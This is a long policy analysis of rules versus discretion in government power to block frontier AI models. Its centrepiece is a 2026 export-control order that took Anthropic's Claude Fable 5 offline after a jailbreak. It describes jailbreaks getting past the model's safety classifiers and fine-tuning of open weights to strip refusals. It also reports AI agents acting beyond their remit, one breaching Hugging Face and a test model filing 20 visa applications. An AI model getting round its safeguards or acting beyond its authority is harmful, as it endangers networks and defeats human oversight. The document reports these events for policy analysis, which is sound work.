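# Should government power to block unsafe AI models be bound by narrow rules or left to discretion?

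## What a power to block an AI model is, and how rules differ from discretion

A power to block an AI model is legal authority to forbid, delay, restrict or reverse the model's deployment. Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Governments consider the power chiefly for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because these could help an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and their developers may fail to control them. The definition includes staff use because harm can start inside the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an AI agent that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran on a model that OpenAI had developed but not released.

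The dispute is over how narrowly the law should define when officials may block a model. A narrow definition lets developers plan and leaves little room for favouritism, but it can miss a danger nobody foresaw. A broad definition lets officials act against such a danger, but it also lets them block one company and spare its rival in exchange for a favour.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, so what a government can stop depends on who holds the file.

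Anthropic and OpenAI keep their model weights and offer hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls. The developer can turn away a user, add a filter or stop answering everybody, and a government can order it to do any of these. But a government's demand can end up cutting off more users than it targets. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how Anthropic cut off every customer in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreign person could use two of its new models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time.

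Moonshot instead put the weights of Kimi K3 online for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can recall the weights after release, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. For example, if a developer has trained its model to refuse to hack, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to hack (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Questions On Open Weights*).

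When a government can block a model depends on whether the model is hosted or its weights are published. An official can let a hosted model go out, watch what happens and still stop it. If the weights are to be published, the official can dependably block the model only before publication. Afterwards, an order can reach websites that offer the file and cloud companies that rent out the hardware to run it, but not the copies on private machines. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a California government report that recommends shutdown powers acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

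Existing US law is poorly suited to blocking releases that cannot be undone. Export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restrictions, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The government used these rules to take down a hosted model, which its developer could have switched off at any time, but they mostly do not apply to models that nobody can recall once they are published.

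Better drafting also would not give the US government much hold over a foreign laboratory whose weights are already online. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If that gap holds, blocking an American model keeps its abilities out of circulation for some months, and probably not much longer.

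### Four forms of blocking

Officials can block a model at different times, and the timing determines who is harmed if they delay. Under a licensing law, an official can refuse a model before release, so delay hurts the developer, whose finished product has to wait. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill would create such a system. An official can also approve a model on conditions, such as extra safeguards or a restricted list of customers. The Commerce Department did this two weeks after its June order, when it let "certain trusted partners" use one of the two Anthropic models, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

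Suspension comes after release, and delay helps the developer because the model stays available until someone acts against it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a suspension power in November 2026. The state's order would take effect at once and remain in force while the developer challenged it, unless a court paused it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. With an injunction, by contrast, the official must first persuade a judge to forbid the deployment. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that uses this approach, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

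Fines are related to a power to block, but they leave the company to decide whether to keep running its model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page that accompanies its legislative proposal, calls for authority to "block or deter" deployment, with civil penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue. Such penalties make running the model expensive, and for a company with enough at stake, the effect may be much the same as a block.

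### Rule, standard, discretion

A rule fixes its conditions in advance, so applying it takes little judgement. A law with a compute threshold, for example, might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An engineer with the training logs could tell whether a given model falls under it, and a second engineer should get the same answer. US export law already controls chips this way, covering those with a "total processing performance" of 4800 or more, an example that appears in the LessWrong post *can we rely on law*.

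A standard, such as "unreasonable risk", states its condition in general terms and leaves someone to decide later whether a particular model meets it. They have to judge how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether the benefits justify it, and careful people will reach different conclusions. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted another standard, a "duty of care" for AI firms, alongside a power to block unsafe models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction for safety requirements in *From Principles to Rules*. They contrast a principle, that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule, that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol.

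Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whether and how to act where the law does not settle the answer. A statute granting discretion in its purest form would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model "whenever the Secretary thinks fit". A developer would have very little basis for challenging such a decision, because the condition is the Secretary's own opinion, whereas under an "unreasonable risk" test it could at least argue that its model's risk was reasonable.

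Existing law contains similar wording. On its face, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way he "deems necessary or appropriate" for national defence, according to the Institute for Law & AI's summary. Yet when the Institute wrote, before the events of 2026, no president had used this allocation power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps partly because nobody was sure how far it legitimately went. The breadth of a power's wording does not show whether officials will use it aggressively or with restraint.

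### The four places where discretion can sit

Most laws combine rules and discretion. A law on blocking AI models has to settle which developers it covers, what triggers action, who finds the facts and which remedy follows. Its drafters can define one of these strictly and another loosely.

Coverage is the easiest part to define precisely. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses two dollar thresholds: training the system must cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Drafters can define coverage by model, by use or by company. Ball (2025), in an essay he co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a debate between the first two options and favors the third. Even a numerical threshold can leave some discretion. The Center for Data Innovation points out that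 the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its thresholds. Developers face a rule at any given time, but the Commission has some freedom to change it.

The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before the official may act. The News International reports that the trigger in Anthropic's draft bill is an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The figures are rule-like, but somebody must still predict the harm and judge whether the threat is "imminent", and that part of the test is a standard.

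The official who signs the order, a court or an independent evaluator may determine the facts. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's own assessment. Much depends on whether the official can disregard the evaluator's findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block a model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". The phrase "in light of" leaves unclear whether an official could still block a model after a reassuring assessment.

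The Kill Switch Act leaves the choice of remedy to discretion. Once a company has reported a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast. The department could also do nothing, and this is the freedom that most allows favouritism. For example, it could order one company to shut down but only phone another that reported a similar incident. California's proposal is stricter about the remedy, since the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

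### Why a narrow power may still be a discretionary one

A power to block AI models is narrow if it covers few risks. It is rule-based if it leaves the official little to decide about the risks it covers. A law can have either property without the other, so the "narrow" power that people who fear abuse often ask for can still leave the official wide discretion.

Amodei's proposal is narrow. It covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate those other risks. Inside the four areas, however, the official applies the word "unacceptable", and could in good faith or bad reach opposite conclusions about two similar models. Nor does the short list shelter many frontier developers, because a model that writes software well will usually raise some question about hacking. Amodei asks separately for protection against political favouritism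 and arbitrary decisions, which he would hardly need to do if naming four risks were protection enough. (He is also an interested party. The June order hit his company's models, and his proposal would bind its competitors along with Anthropic itself.)

A power to block models can also be broad but leave no room for discretion. A law that held back every model above a compute threshold for 90 days, whatever the model could do, would catch harmless models along with dangerous ones, and many people would think it a bad law. But the official enforcing it would have no say over which models were held back, and so would have no favorable decision to sell.

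### The main positions, and US law in December 2026

Amodei and Anthropic favor a narrow statutory power, under which Congress names the risks and officials may act only on those. Others want a broad and flexible power. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold public charters and to get federal approval before releasing any high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Opponents of any power to block models expect it to do more harm than the models would. The Cato Institute comes close to this view in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which ranks the harm that restriction does to innovation and liberty above the security risk of open models.

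Congress has not chosen among them. As of early December 2026, no federal statute lets an official block an AI model because it is unsafe. The executive branch relies on older powers, such as the export controls it used in June, and on formally voluntary arrangements. One such arrangement is a framework that followed Executive Order 14409, also issued in June. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as de facto licensing, meaning that developers need official approval in practice though no law requires it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

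Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress (SAFE AI, MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act), each of which would let the government block dangerous models. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The balance in Congress is also about to change, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

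The states have gone further than Congress, mostly by requiring disclosure. In California, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. California cannot order the emergency shutdowns its governor has proposed unless the legislature passes a new law.

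## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic claimed that no model was stronger at cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, which has the same abilities but uses classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. The case for selling Fable 5 to everybody depended heavily on those classifiers, because customers who found a way around them (a jailbreak) might get the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

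Anthropic admitted at launch that it probably could not rule out a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was already making progress towards one. Its researcher Xander Davies wrote on launch day that his team had extracted malicious answers within a few hours of getting access. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that after two more days the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row.

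The report that alarmed Washington seems to have come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

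Accounts differ on when Anthropic's reported 90-minute deadline applied. Fortune places it before the export controls, while Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats it as the time allowed for obeying the export order. Fortune's version fits the timeline better. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect at once. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., more than four hours later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

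The letter restricted access by foreigners only. Because Anthropic could not tell them from Americans, it turned off both models for everyone, including hospitals that British lawmakers said were using Fable 5, as Maldonado notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would lead to a complete shutdown and wanted one. That is plausible, since they had asked for a withdrawal the same day, but it is an inference. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

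Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued daily. On 26 June Commerce allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### The legal route

Commerce used export control law to restrict the two models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can add items to a public control list, which binds every exporter. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. That requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to propose a rule and invite comments first.

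Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence before sending either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", and that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff.

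Lutnick relied on the deemed-export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a chipmaker that shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas is treated as having exported them to China.

It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives any technology, since the user gets an answer and the weights stay on the server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote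 access and would have little point if BIS already had that power.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that access to a model should not count as an export just because someone could copy the model through its answers. It compares this with how the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but exempts object code, which computers run, even though a patient engineer can work back from object code to source code.

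One argument for Commerce is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about foreign laboratories doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But this reasoning would justify controls only on some answers. To cut off every foreign user, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

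The grounds Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One was a regulation on "military-intelligence" uses, which applies to certain countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted Canadians and Britons just as much. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

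Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members asked him whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

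Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The later analyses are more sceptical. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority, though courts have limited power to review export controls. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

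### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court", according to Tom's Hardware. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council.

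Another official told Axios that the model could return only after the government had hardened its own national security systems, which the official said could happen within a few weeks. By Sacks's account, Anthropic could end the ban by repairing its product, but under this other condition even a perfect repair might not have been enough.

Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much weaker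 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, which does have some outside support. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who said that what Amazon's paper described should never have triggered an export control. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper.

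More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The Atlantic Council puts the number above 100. If Moussouris was right, few or none of the other signatories had read the paper. Their letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought about a flaw like the one Anthropic described, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's description.

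Part of the disagreement is about how to judge the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic looked at what this one had produced, which was work that weaker models could do. Sacks was concerned about the abilities the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic itself says Fable 5 has stronger hacking abilities than its rivals, so a hole in its safeguards could eventually matter more than the same hole in GPT-5.5's. The British test results make that a reasonable worry, but Wheatley found no clear link between those results and the order, and Sacks based his public case on the trusted partner's report. Anthropic responds that the Amazon technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

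It is harder to establish whether Amodei refused to cooperate. Axios' source at Anthropic says Amodei and colleagues spoke with officials after learning export rules were coming, and explained why they thought the jailbreak was relatively simple. Anthropic's 30 June chronology leaves out the demand to fix or withdraw the model. The eventual fix required training a new classifier, which the company could hardly have built and tested in 90 minutes. If that was the deadline, Amodei could realistically comply only by withdrawing the model, and "refused to fix it" may mean little more than that he would not withdraw it.

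Commerce seems to have treated comparable models differently. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The four House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether unrestricted models had the ability that concerned the department.

OpenAI also faced limits. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. That request came before a general release, whereas Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, when hundreds of millions of people already had access to its model.

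### The terms on which Commerce lifted the order

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick listed Anthropic's three commitments in his letter of 30 June: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the decision and the need for a licence "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what change would count, and he promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

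By Anthropic's account of the arrangement, its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with significant computing power for government research. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when Commerce forced it offline.

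Better classifiers directly address the Amazon report, but the promises about future models and computing power go well beyond it. Anthropic presents these promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. They may be sensible, but the parties negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Commerce required.

Commerce also kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access, although it no longer needed a licence. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No statute required Anthropic to get that approval.

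### How much the law left to officials

Export law gave Lutnick wide discretion over coverage, trigger, fact-finding and remedy alike.

The order defined its coverage by naming one company and two models. Mayer Brown describes an alternative in which the Bureau of Industry and Security identifies the technical features that concern it and publishes a control based on them. Every developer whose model had those features would then have needed a licence, including any the administration favoured.

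The regulation's trigger is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in military-intelligence use. This is a loose standard, and Lutnick did not explain how the models met it. Everyone involved has talked about a jailbreak instead, but a jailbreak by an American company's researchers does not by itself show that a foreign military was about to benefit. According to Semafor, officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the regulation better, but how much it contributed to the order is unclear.

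Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that work. Lutnick's letter contained no evaluation that Anthropic could dispute, and the procedure did not require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger before the order took effect.

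The remedy was about as broad as possible. Maldonado argues that Commerce should have told Anthropic about the flaw in confidence, given the company a fixed period to repair it, and escalated only if the repair failed. She points out that Mythos 5 came back with access limited to vetted institutions, so a narrower restriction was possible. Her argument is persuasive if the flaw was minor. But if it was as serious as Sacks claimed, a repair period would have left a dangerous model in public use, and a temporary shutdown is easier to defend.

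There is less evidence about why officials acted. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to stop working with the company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had earlier advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China. The claim that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic is an inference from these facts, and Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason (Reece, 2026).

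Some facts count against the inference. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be strange if it had wanted to ruin the company. But a government that wanted concessions would also have lifted the controls quickly once it got them. Written findings at the time of the order would have helped outsiders test these explanations.

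Whatever the motive, other developers now know that BIS is willing to use this power. Kessler told the committee in July that companies understand BIS has "tools" to limit the spread of models whose developers do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

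## Voluntary review and control without a statute

The voluntary process that Kessler had in mind grew out of alarm over an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in early April 2026 and kept it from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of critical software. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that let defenders scan their own code. When Anthropic planned to admit more, the White House objected, although no statute required the company to seek its approval.

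### The objection to wider access for Mythos Preview

Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to its Mythos model. Administration officials told the company they disagreed with the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the number as 120, which probably includes the first 50.

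Officials had some reason to worry about security, since a small group in a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. But officials also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and lists the National Security Agency (NSA) among the organisations with access.

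A government that wants faster service is acting as a customer, and a safety law with a defined trigger would not normally let it delay other customers for that reason. Without such a law, officials could raise safety and their own need for faster service together, and outsiders could not tell how much each concern counted.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 organisations, twice the number officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) refers to "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry and the US government, but mentions no formal approval. The officials' objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month at most. Anthropic might have been free to ignore the objection, but it had good reason to cooperate, because it had only recently begun to mend relations with the administration after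 refusing the military unconditional use of its software.

### What the executive order of 2 June promised

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because a similar policy worried him, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. An earlier draft included a request that developers provide 90 days of access before release, and the signed order shortened that to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

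The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

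The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports describe the period as a wait before public release. No clause limits how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. For example, a developer that gave officials access on 1 March could bring in its partners on 31 March and still not know when officials would be content with a public launch.

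The order's section on model releases also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Another clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court.

Ten days later, Commerce restricted Fable 5 under export law. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sees a "stark contradiction" between the order and the administration's actions. He is right that the policy changed, but Commerce did not breach the order's text, which left export powers unchanged.

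### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. The official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Although the order had directed agencies to design the framework with developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

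More than ten companies attended the briefing. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials said they would give details only to those present and would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now. The review therefore leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release, which are probably the ones it should test first if its purpose is to catch dangers before it is too late.

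The framework was unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner lists questions this leaves unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5. Companies that officials did not brief had to decide whether to volunteer for terms they had not read.

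The hacking test should stay secret for a good reason: a developer that knew exactly what it measured could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not justify withholding the timetable, the grounds on which officials may ask for a delay, or what a developer can do if it disagrees. Before the briefing, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and what had justified the export restrictions on Anthropic.

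### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. It told the government who its first users were, and officials reportedly had to approve them one by one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open one.

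On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The limited preview had by then lasted only twelve days, but OpenAI could not have known in June how long it would last, because no published rule set a limit. If the government had asked for three months, OpenAI would have had no formal way to appeal.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

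On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

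The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also leaves open turning the measures into law later. The White House set a 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors, which makes that voluntary commitment look more like an instruction.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around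 the beginning of February 2027.

The force was telling AI companies by 13 October, before producing its own report, to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it at once, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. An Anthropic test model had prompted the instruction by submitting 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty for failing to report and no means of checking.

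Clayton's remarks suggest that the duty to report had no clear legal basis. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he said on 17 October that the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The task force would have had much less to consider if the law already required companies to report.

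On 4 November Michael said the force would set out "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that "535 legislators" might otherwise write a regulation that killed the industry.

No such list had appeared in news coverage by 3 December. The closest document is guidance the Justice Department announced that day on how prosecutors will evaluate the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on automated authority, continuing monitoring and independent testing. It may help a company avoid prosecution, but it does not list the laws under which the government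 can stop a release. A complete list would have had to state whether export law applies to hosted models, the point most in dispute since June.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a new frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He relies heavily on the timing of OpenAI's limited launch, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and reads that order as an implicit threat to every developer.

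Conner worries about how a president could use this control. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he allows that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate, or that another administration might have done the same. He wants the executive branch to have a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

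Whether developers need approval in practice depends on what happens to one that declines. Officially, it faces no consequences, but there is little evidence of how the government would actually respond. The order against Anthropic came out of a dispute about a particular flaw in a model already on sale. Agencies had not yet designed the framework, so Commerce cannot have been punishing Anthropic for skipping it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had refused.

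The best evidence for Conner's view is Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools". A developer's lawyers would be foolish to ignore that remark, whatever the executive order disclaims. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave Yicai a similar view. She described a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

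Companies may also have their own reasons to cooperate. Even if BIS had no tools at all, no developer would want to be the one that skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. So OpenAI's consent does not prove that it feared BIS, although Altman's complaint suggests that it would not have chosen the delay.

On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair description for large American developers whose hosted models are good at hacking. It does not fit open-weight developers, because officials have told them they are outside the review for now. It also may not fit a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen, because the order's test covers only cyber abilities.

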